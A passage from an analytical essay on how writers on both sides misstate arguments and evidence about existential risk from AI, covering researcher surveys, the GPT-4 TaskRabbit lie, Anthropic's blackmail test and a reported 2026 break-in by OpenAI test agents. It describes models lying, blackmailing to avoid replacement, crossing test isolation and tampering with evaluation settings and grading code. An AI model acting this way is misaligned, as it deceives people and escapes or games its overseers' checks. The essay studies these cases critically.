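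The number of checkpoints matters less than whether they fail together. If each of five checkpoints has a 50 percent chance of stopping a disaster and they work independently, a disaster gets past all five about 3 percent of the time. If a single cause, such as commercial competition, defeats either all five or none, a disaster gets past them 50 percent of the time.

### A page of rebuttals

The campaign group PauseAI published *Rebutting skeptical arguments about AI existential risks*, a page that gives short replies to six skeptical claims without naming any skeptics. The page summarizes a long survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), *AI Risk Skepticism*, which does name them, so readers can check who holds some of these views.

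Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy separate denialists, who dismiss the danger, from skeptics, who accept some risk but doubt its extent. PauseAI calls both groups skeptics and concludes that "dismissing AI existential risks outright seems unwise", which Grace would agree with. However, PauseAI's low opinion of the arguments was already in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's paper. They say in their abstract that they classify skeptical views "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which leaves no category for a view that might be correct.

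The first claim PauseAI answers is that we'll have a long time to prepare because human-level AI is still far away. On this subject, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy cite Rohin Shah, among others. In 2019, Shah put the chance of things going well by default at 90 percent. He argued that gradual progress would give people room to solve problems, whenever human-level AI arrives. PauseAI replies that safety research needs ample time even if powerful AI is distant. This is a good answer to someone who wants to postpone the research, but it doesn't address the position of Shah, who is a safety researcher himself.

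PauseAI reports that skeptics think AI lacks emotions and consciousness, and replies that AI doesn't need either to be dangerous. Some skeptics do argue this way. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, attributed the worry about AI to underestimating how hard it is to build "sentient volitional intelligence", and Marc Andreessen argued that AI has no goals because it isn't alive. But nothing in Grace's gaps, *AI as Normal Technology* or the checkpoints argument depends on consciousness. PauseAI's reply therefore works against Andreessen, but is an attack on a weak man if it is presented as a reply to skepticism as a whole.

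PauseAI misses the better skeptical argument about power. It says skeptics see no path to "unlimited intelligence and power" and accuses them of underestimating exponential progress. But Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that capabilities will keep rising. They deny that greater capability must bring greater power, and PauseAI replies by asserting, without argument, that AI will probably surpass human control eventually.

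It adds that a single uncontrolled AI system could "potentially cause harm". Few skeptics deny that, and such harm falls well short of human extinction. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also substitute harm for extinction. They report an argument that existential risk depends on a long chain of conditions, any of which could fail, and answer that AI is already harmful. The roboticist Alan Winfield, one of their sources for the argument, also thought that people should be cautious and prepared.

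### Retelling the stronger arguments

The AI Futures Project gives Narayanan and Kapoor a much better hearing and quotes them at length. It estimates that they expect 50 to 100 years to pass before anything more radical happens, and it says clearly that this is its own guess. But it also says that AI stays "minimally-intelligent and unagentic" in their scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the AI in their scenario is "far more advanced than it is today", and they discuss how people would supervise AI agents.

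This misstates a named opponent's view, and the error affects the argument. The AI Futures Project uses it to concede that monitoring and access limits might work indefinitely on such feeble systems, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor claim that they would work on much stronger ones. Correcting the error doesn't defeat the AI Futures Project's main objection, which compares those defenses to a good password that stops ordinary criminals but not Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency. That comparison applies to any AI capable enough to resemble an intelligence agency, so the remaining question is whether such an AI is possible.

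The word "normal" makes misreading easier. A reviewer for the legal site Jotwell liked the label but predicted that it would lead to "constructive misinterpretation". In *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a reader suspected that the view allows for something very like human-level AI within decades and thought "normal" was the wrong word. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, clarified that the essay did not call AI boring or unimportant. Supporters can misread the essay too. Interest in it surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warned that anyone converted by a single product might not understand the thesis.

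A retelling can also turn a modest doubt into an absolute one. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a forum post, lists dozens of positions, each meant to defeat the case for AI risk on its own, which only an extreme position can do. The closest position to Grace's suggestion that the market may favor less zealous systems is the claim that every superintelligence will be built without goals and stay that way. Near the end, the post corrects this by noting that weaker versions of several positions can add up to a low risk.

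It also cites a British poll of people who put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent. The most popular reason, chosen by 61 percent, was that something else would destroy civilization first. About a third said AI wouldn't be able to defeat humanity, and a similar share said it wouldn't want to. Public skepticism, then, isn't a simplified form of Grace's arguments or of Narayanan and Kapoor's.

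Some alarmed writers treat skepticism as a problem to manage. Yampolskiy (2021), in an earlier paper also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, compared it to other kinds of scientific skepticism and proposed ways to reduce it among AI researchers. He had been provoked by critics who insulted safety researchers, and he collected their insults, including "crazy" and "AI weenies". Swoboda and colleagues make a fairer complaint, that academic journals contain few rigorous statements of the skeptical case. But they cite Thorstad only for a blog post on distraction and leave out his work on the singularity hypothesis.

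### Forecasts that failed

Alarmed writers are right that some skeptics badly underestimated AI. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a speaker who said in 2017 that robots would never do creative things. In 2022, Grace mentioned AI art systems as ordinary tools.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy changed his mind faster. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) recounts that in October 2025 he said AI agents would take another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Karpathy had doubted the speed of progress, which is different from doubting that advanced AI would be dangerous.

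Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in April 2025 that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest. Eight months later, Karpathy described a "magnitude-9 earthquake" in the field. Narayanan and Kapoor's description is now out of date, but their forecast that hospitals and other safety-critical users will adopt AI slowly has not been settled.

Other arguments were reasonable when skeptics made them but are now out of date. In 2015 the computer scientist Michael Littman compared proposing specific safety mechanisms to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Researchers now run safety experiments on working models, so the comparison no longer holds.

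Brooks published dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and scores them every year, which makes his forecasts easy to check. He still maintains that a technology takes decades to reshape the world economy. If he is wrong, the case for slow adoption fails, but Grace's doubts about goals and values don't depend on timing.

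## Survey figures, experiments and incidents in alarmed writing

Alarmed writers often cite what AI researchers believe and what AI systems have already done. One popular claim is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing human extinction. This claim has a real source, as do most of the stories about AI systems that lie, blackmail or break into computers. The retellings usually go wrong by dropping a condition.

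### "Half of AI researchers"

In 2022 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, wrote to people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. About 17 percent, or 738 people, replied. In one question, AI Impacts asked them to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to say how good or bad this would be for humanity in the long run. Of those who answered, 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to the worst category, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

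AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports a median answer of 5 percent, the same as in 2016. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, the median could be 5 percent even though slightly fewer than half of respondents said 10 percent or more.

AI Impacts also asked smaller groups directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table compares the 2022 answers with those from a larger 2023 survey, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

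| What the question asked about | 2022: answers, median, mean | 2023: answers, median, mean |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, if machines outdo people at every task | 559, 5%, 14% | 2,704, 5%, 9% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 149, 5%, 15.7% | 1,321, 5%, 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 162, 10%, 20.5% | 661, 10%, 19.4% |
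| AI advances causing it within 100 years | not asked | 655, 5%, 14.4% |

A survey figure on the risk of human extinction from AI spread as a slogan in the spring of 2023. In March, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who campaign for safer technology, said in their talk *The A.I. Dilemma* that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of humans going extinct because they couldn't control AI. Later that month they joined the historian Yuval Noah Harari in a New York Times essay that compared AI to an airplane that half of its engineers say, as you board, has a 10 percent chance of crashing. They described the people surveyed as more than 700 academics and researchers behind the leading AI companies. In April the physicist Max Tegmark wrote in Time that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction.

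Each version left out something different. Harris and Raskin's talk left out disempowerment. The New York Times essay left out control, even though the median was 10 percent only for the question about control. It also attributed the answer to everyone who took the survey, and AI Impacts had chosen those people for their conference papers, not for working at leading companies. Tegmark left out both control and disempowerment. A researcher who sees a 9 percent chance of humanity permanently losing power and a 1 percent chance of it dying out would answer "10 percent" to the survey, and Tegmark's sentence would turn that into a 10 percent chance of extinction.

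In a post that April called *Do half of AI researchers believe that there's a 10% chance AI will kill us all?*, Melanie Mitchell traced the slogan to the survey question about control, which only 162 people had answered. Their median answer was 10 percent, so "half of AI researchers" meant about 81 people.

A sample of 162 can still be informative. If the 162 people were a random sample of AI researchers, the margin of error on a share near one half would be about 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 162), or 8 percentage points, so the true share would probably be between 42 and 58 percent. Mitchell was right that the slogan left out how few people it was based on, but the small sample alone doesn't show that the slogan was false.

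### The missing 96 percent

AI Impacts invited roughly 4,300 people to take its 2022 survey. One question about extinction was answered by 162 of them (3.8 percent) and another by 149 (3.5 percent). Some critics, in turn, wrongly concluded that only 3 or 4 percent of researchers had been willing to answer these questions.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that nearly everyone answered the questions they saw. To fit more questions into a short survey, AI Impacts shows most of them to only a randomly chosen 5 to 50 percent of respondents. A small number of answers to a question therefore doesn't mean that the other respondents refused to answer it.

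In the 2023 survey, the three questions about extinction or disempowerment got 1,321, 661 and 655 answers. Nobody received more than one of them, so 2,637 of the 2,778 respondents, or 95 percent, answered some version. The median answer would still be 5 percent in the worst case Grace considers, in which the least worried 5 percent dropped out before the end and the least worried 5 percent of the rest skipped the question.

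A better objection is that most of the researchers invited did not take part. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15 percent replied. Suppose half of those who replied gave a risk of 10 percent or more. The share among everyone invited could then be anywhere from about 7.5 to 92.5 percent, depending on how the rest would have answered. The survey is useful only if there is some reason to think that those who replied resemble those who didn't.

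Grace gives several reasons to doubt that alarmed researchers were more likely to answer the survey. The invitation called the topic "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply, but those who did gave higher estimates of the risk, so a more representative sample would look more worried in that respect. Women were also less likely to reply and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have joined the survey out of alarm, and their median estimate of the risk was also 5 percent.

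That supports the median of 5 percent better than it supports the slogan. Grace and her co-authors found that people who had thought more about the subject seemed to give higher numbers. Too many such people in the sample could raise the share who say "10 percent or more" without moving the median. About 10 percent of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the subject. In the most extreme case, all of them gave 10 percent or more and none belonged in the sample. Removing them would lower the highest 2023 result from 51 to about 46 percent, and the lowest from 38 to about 31. At least three in ten of the remaining respondents would still be seriously worried.

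### How wrong the slogan is

The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two and got almost four times as many replies. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 48 to 38 percent. On the questions about extinction or disempowerment, that share ranged from 41 to 51 percent, depending on the wording. AI Impacts summarized these results as "a third to a half" of participants, which is more accurate than the slogan and about as short.

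The slogan's number was nearly right for 2022 but somewhat too high for 2023, when only the question about control produced a majority. Its description of the outcome is less accurate, because "extinction" leaves out the alternative that the survey questions also included. Even with both mistakes corrected, many researchers consider a permanent catastrophe reasonably likely. A skeptic who refutes the claim of "half" and concludes that researchers aren't worried is attacking a weak man.

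The airplane comparison is harder to defend. Aircraft engineers can estimate the chance of a crash from tests and millions of flights, but AI researchers have no comparable record for estimating the chance of extinction. Grace and her co-authors warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. The group asked about extinction through loss of control gave a mean of 19.4 percent, while the group asked about extinction from AI in general gave 16.2 percent, even though the general question includes loss of control and so can't have the lower probability. With groups this large, chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in a hundred surveys, so the wording probably affected the answers.

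Predictions about dates were even less consistent. Respondents as a group gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same chance for every *occupation* only by 2116. In a related study by other researchers, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some unlikely events.

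Some AI researchers criticized the questions in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, partly because some of them assume that machines will someday outperform people at everything. That is a good objection to quoting the 38 percent without this condition, but it doesn't apply to the direct questions about extinction, which make no such assumption and produced higher numbers. Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen. Respondents may have had anything in mind, from a sudden takeover to a gradual loss of power, so the survey can't show which version of the argument researchers accept.

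The article's subheading says only that the survey "may have been biased", but its headline states as fact that the survey exaggerates the risks. The survey measured opinions, so even a badly biased sample would exaggerate how worried researchers are, not how dangerous AI is. The article also describes news headlines from January 2024 that said researchers think there is a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. That wording makes a median sound like a consensus, but the middle 90 percent of answers to the general question ran from 0 to 70 percent, as Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

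Retellings on both sides also tend to leave out what else the respondents believed. In 2023, 68 percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and about 70 percent wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. More than half of those asked thought people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can believe there is a 10 percent chance of disaster and also think most public fears are confused, without contradiction.

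AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, with 1,580 respondents, and posted the report in September 2026, when the answers were about two years old. The report's title, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, is still easy to quote as news. AI Impacts' website also calls the 2024 survey the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

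### The same number in other places

Newer figures can be misread in the same ways. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in late 2025 and judged that 18 of them had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if business continued as usual. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. That loss is a tenth of the damage in Joseph Carlsmith's fourth premise and far short of extinction. The experts thought practical precautions would reduce the number of such risks from 18 to five, and the five included environmental harm and unemployment.

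Kauk put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models, and their median answer was exactly 10 percent. The middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower range than the researchers'. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18 percent of the models' explanations, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo what people have published. A writer who cites both the researchers and the models may therefore be counting the same opinions twice.

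Statements by individuals carry conditions too. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) makes clear that this estimate assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (2026), the physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro worries about what happens when people repeat "could kill us all by the end of the decade" as if it set a date.

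### Three older stories

In 2017 Facebook researchers trained two chatbots to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls. They rewarded the bots for good deals but not for proper English, and the bots drifted into repetitive phrases that made little sense to people. The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with humans, so they changed the training. The Telegraph's headline, "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", suggests that the engineers were frightened, when they had only corrected a poorly chosen reward. The drift was harmless, but like the simulated claw's fake grasp, it came from a reward that didn't fully capture what the researchers wanted.

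When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report described a test by the Alignment Research Center. The model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

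A researcher operated the website for GPT-4 when it hired a human, though in popular versions of the story the model goes online and hires the person by itself. In the wider test, the model was ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources without help. But nobody told it to lie, so anyone who dismisses the whole story as staged because of the researcher's role is ignoring a lie that GPT-4 came up with.

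The drone story was not based on an experiment. At a London conference in May 2023, a US Air Force colonel, Tucker Hamilton, described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone that scored points for destroying targets killed its operator because the operator sometimes told it not to fire. News outlets around the world repeated the story. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken, that the scenario was a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

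Alarmed writers who still cite the drone thought experiment as a test result are wrong. But the scenario is much like Stuart Russell's coffee robot, which disables anyone who might switch it off. Russell's argument never relied on the drone story, so the correction removes a piece of supposed evidence without weakening his argument.

### Anthropic's blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic published a test of its new model, Claude Opus 4. Researchers invented a company, told the model it was an assistant there, and gave it access to the company's emails. Some emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and others revealed that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The researchers also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

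In an Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4 often threatened to expose an affair if it was replaced. It did so in 84 percent of runs even when the emails it was given described the new system as more capable and as sharing its values. Anthropic said it had designed the scenario to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. When given more options, the model strongly preferred milder methods, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

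TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", but no engineer had tried to take it offline, and the person it threatened was fictional. The BBC News headline, "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed", was at least explicitly conditional, but it left out the affair, the instruction about long-term consequences and the lack of alternatives. Without those details, readers can't tell how unusual the situation was. Both articles described the test more fully below the headline, but many people see only the headline.

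The 84 percent is a conditional probability, like each of the figures in Carlsmith's calculation. The chance of blackmail in ordinary use is the chance that a model ends up in a situation like the one tested, multiplied by the chance that it then chooses blackmail. Anthropic measured only the second chance. Suppose such a situation arises in one of every 100,000 office jobs that companies give to an AI, and that the model behaves as it did in the test. A million jobs would then produce ten of these situations and about eight blackmail attempts. That is far less than "AI blackmails people 84 percent of the time" suggests, but eight attempts would still be a serious problem for a company, even though the test was artificial.

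A follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), tried a similar scenario on 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent, though some other models rarely did. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, the blackmail stopped. Telling the models not to do this reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it. Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of this behavior in real use.

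Skeptics can fairly point out that the researchers looked for a scenario that would produce blackmail, so a high rate there shows that the behavior is possible, not that it is common. The objection is weaker for other companies' models, since a scenario that only exploited some quirk of Claude shouldn't have worked so well on them.

The objection that "it was only role-play" is partly true. The company was fictional, and an affair that turns up in the emails just when the AI needs leverage looks like a plot device. A model trained on many stories might simply continue this one in the obvious way. The follow-up study gives some reason to doubt that this is the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 55 percent of the time when it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent when it stated that it was in a test. One would expect the opposite if it had only been playing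 along with an obvious fiction. This evidence is not conclusive, though, because what a model writes about its situation may not drive its behavior.

Role-play can also do harm. A language model that plays a blackmailer while connected to a real email account sends real threats, whatever is going on inside it. To show that the test doesn't matter, a skeptic would have to argue that models won't get into such situations or that companies won't let them send the emails. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this way when they propose limiting access and monitoring AI systems, and their argument is much better than "only role-play".

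### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, some AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

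Retellings can easily lose these details. "1,200 AIs attacked a company" counts every agent that used the message board as an attacker. Even the figure of 700 can mislead, because if the agents ran on the same model, their actions are closer to one tendency repeated 700 times than to 700 independent decisions. "AI agents turned to hacking" leaves out that OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity, so computer attacks were close to their assigned work. The agents went wrong by crossing the boundaries of the test and attacking an outside organization.

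"AI tried to break free" gets the motive wrong. According to METR, the agents wanted information about their scores, which doesn't suggest a plan to escape control for good. Reports can also change what OpenAI is accused of. California alleges in its lawsuit over the break-in that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, but the Los Angeles Times headline said the company was accused of building AI "without safeguards". OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, and the isolation failed. Having no safeguards is reckless, but safeguards can also fail because a company misjudged what its systems could do.

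The break-in was real even though the test was artificial, so it can't be dismissed as only a test, which was a reasonable point about the blackmail scenario. OpenAI reported that something similar happened on its own computers on July 19, when five agents built on other agents' work to change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. Saying that the agents were only trying to do well doesn't answer the technical argument, which doesn't require any worse motive. The simulated claw was also trying to score well, but it couldn't reach anyone outside its simulation.

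The incident is therefore better evidence than the blackmail test that an AI agent can cause unplanned harm outside a laboratory, but weaker evidence of self-preservation. According to METR, the agents were looking for information about scoring, not trying to avoid shutdown. An alarmed writer who combines the two into one story about an AI that fears replacement and hacks its way out is describing something that neither Anthropic nor METR found.

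The break-in supports Carlsmith's claim that systems sometimes seek access they weren't given, but it did far less than the trillion dollars of damage his argument involves. It is also a reason for somewhat less confidence in Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, since limits on access were supposed to contain the agents and didn't. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people detected the attack, investigated it and published the results while the damage was still limited. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and alarmed writers who cite it can't also say that there will be no warning.

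## Arguments about motive instead of content

When OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", a skeptic could have replied that the damage was limited, or that OpenAI profits when customers think its models are powerful. Only the reply about damage addresses the danger itself. Profit may explain why the company spoke, but the danger could be large or small whatever OpenAI's reasons were.

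An ad hominem fallacy is an irrelevant personal attack made in place of a reply to an argument. It differs from a straw man because the critic may report the argument accurately and still not answer it. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases, especially unconscious ones, can make such attacks seem effective even to people who recognize that they are irrelevant.

### When motive is evidence

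Motive matters when someone asks people to take their word for something. Readers can examine each of the six premises in Joseph Carlsmith's argument no matter who wrote it. An employee who says that a company's unreleased models are dangerous is giving testimony, so readers have to consider whether the employee is honest and well informed. Some documents combine argument and testimony. METR's report on Anthropic gives its reasoning, but readers have to take the redacted evidence on trust.

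In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price notes that people who warn of a danger often face attacks on their character and motives. He says good safety procedures try to filter out these attacks, unless they bear on the credibility of the advice.

An expert's motive for giving a warning can stop the warning from counting as evidence of danger, but it doesn't turn the warning into evidence of safety. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a technology is dangerous, and expects an honest expert to give a warning 80 percent of the time if it is dangerous and 10 percent of the time if it isn't. A warning raises the reader's estimate to 47 percent. If the reader then learns that the expert earns money from warnings and would have given one 80 percent of the time in either case, the estimate returns to 10 percent, where it was before the warning.

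### Marketing by fear

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10 percent. Within a week, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were calling for slower development. Natasha Lennard wondered in The Intercept why three multibillionaires would agree that their own products might be too dangerous, and whether this was more hype to attract investment (*Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, 2026).

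The charge that these warnings are marketing assumes that a machine capable of ending the world must also be good at office work. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, David Karpf (2026) offers a version of the charge in which insiders believe their warnings, but the warnings also produce another round of hype. He may be right about the hype, but a true warning could produce it too.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, calls the marketing charge and two others "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried, that company leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

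For outside experts, Alexander cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey, in which over half of the respondents put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 percent or more. Most of them were academics with no company affiliation, so a wish to sell AI products doesn't explain their answers. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and says neither was affiliated with a major AI company. This is wrong about Hinton, who by Alexander's own account left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Hinton's case is better evidence of sincerity than a lack of affiliation would be, since he gave up a job. So did Coxon, who probably also gave up shares worth millions of dollars, though Karpf expected him to find another well-paid job in AI safety within a week.

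Alexander's historical evidence is stronger. In October 2013 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, debated the risk from superintelligence at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei didn't work in tech, so he can't have invented the fear to sell Claude.

That doesn't explain why he and his rivals spoke up together in September 2026. Lennard finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing. But *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) links the calls for a slowdown to a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies.

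Some evidence supports Alexander's claim that a marketing plot would be foolish. Lennard herself mentions that AI stocks fell amid the warnings, and Curi and Caputo report that the political attacks on Amodei worried investors as Anthropic prepared to go public. However, a few days of falling prices are weak evidence about the long run, and companies sometimes adopt foolish plans.

### Regulatory capture

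Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to protect themselves instead of the public, for example by making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors. Alexander calls regulatory capture the most popular of the three stories about AI companies. In the simplest form of the story, the companies exaggerate the danger so that governments will trust only a few large firms to build AI.

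*The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, makes a better version of the motive argument. It argues that restrictions on AI research would leave the technology in the hands of an "unaccountable monopoly", while the public would understand AI less and have fewer tools to defend itself against misuse. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an earlier Noema essay by Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, makes a narrower point. It accepts that limits on releasing AI models openly make sense if the aim is to prevent a rogue AI, but warns that the same limits could reduce transparency and make monopolies harder to prevent.

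These are predictions about what the rules would do, and they could come true even if all the rules' supporters are sincere. Amodei's record since 2013 is therefore evidence against a plot, but not against these predictions. Alexander gave an example himself two weeks after defending the companies. *Against SURA* (Alexander 2026) argues against the view that safety-minded companies must stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Alexander prefers a global pause, but if that fails, he wants those companies as far ahead as possible so that they can spend their lead on safety research.

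In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) compares this fallback with an openly domineering plan for American AI and concludes that the two are basically the same in practice. That goes a little too far, because Alexander's plan is a second choice and includes a pause for research. But Buterin is right that good intentions can give a small group enormous power. Whether that is worse than letting everyone build the technology depends on how dangerous the technology is, so the charge of capture can't replace an argument about the danger.

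Karpf makes nearly the opposite complaint about AI insiders. He says they want the industry to regulate itself, or at most to write agreements for governments to enforce. A critic who accuses "the AI industry" of wanting both strict laws and no laws may be combining the views of different people, the error Augustus De Morgan described.

### A substitute religion

According to Reason, many AI researchers have an "almost religious belief" in superintelligence. Karpf goes further and compares rationalism, an online movement devoted to better reasoning, with Scientology. Lennard finds "theological overtones" in predictions that AI will bring either destruction or salvation.

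A resemblance to religion doesn't show that a prediction is false, since a forecast of nuclear war also describes the end of the world. The charge is more useful as a reason to doubt that safety researchers' opinions are independent. Karpf says that practically everyone in AI safety belongs to the rationalist community, and that their careers, fortunes and love lives depend on it. If he is right, a hundred safety researchers who agree may be repeating one opinion they learned from the same people, which is a good reason not to judge the risk by how many of them agree. The objection is weaker against AI Impacts' 2023 survey, where respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median estimate as the rest.

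Besides using the label, Reason lists assumptions that a reader can dispute, such as the idea that a system could become smarter than people and still pursue an arbitrary goal, and links to Katja Grace's objections.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in Prospect magazine, the science writer Philip Ball similarly argues that technology companies cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. His best point is that journalists assumed Coxon and Hubinger must know best because they help build AI, when building a system doesn't qualify anyone to estimate the chance of human extinction.

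The article's subheading describes the extinction story as "imposed by the AI industry itself". Yet Ball mentions earlier warnings by Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who didn't work for AI companies. He also writes that the real counterargument concerns the framing, not the numbers or probabilities. This replaces an argument about the risk with a charge about motive, since a company could frame the danger in a self-serving way and still be right about its size.

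### Distraction from present harms

The distraction charge doesn't have to depend on motives. Lennard says that whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk is a "highly convenient" way to avoid dealing with harms that AI already causes. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) gives an example. In the spring of 2026, a US military analyst used a chatbot to prepare a report on a Chinese ship, and the chatbot invented a cargo of parts for a nuclear weapons program. Military planes had already taken off for an operation to board the ship when officials discovered the mistake. The article says that rogue agents and future superintelligence deserve attention, but that the fixation on them makes people forget cases like this.

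Alexander's evidence of sincerity answers the claim that companies are *trying* to distract the public. He doesn't say who holds that view, but it isn't a hollow man, since Price quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that compared talk of doomsday to "a magician's sleight of hand". The evidence doesn't answer Lennard or Jacobin, because a sincere warning can distract people just as well as a cynical one.

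Richards and his co-authors explain how distraction could work. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, and researchers have limited time and money. People also copy each other's worries. They point out that society spends little on deflecting asteroids because an impact that could wipe us out is so unlikely.

In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Faine Greenwood (2026) satirically imagines a country that ignores aviation experts and pays bloggers to study how superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and attack people with drones.

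Both comparisons assume that an AI takeover is very unlikely, which is the point in dispute. Richards and his co-authors compare the case for prioritizing extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty is worth avoiding however unlikely it is. Price replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. He argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He also sees no reason to choose between present and future risks, though he accepts that time and money are limited.

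### Testing the distraction charge

The main test comes from Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited samples balanced for gender and ideology.

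One group read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

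The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows the differences in those ratings, and its last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because testing many hypotheses produces some false alarms.

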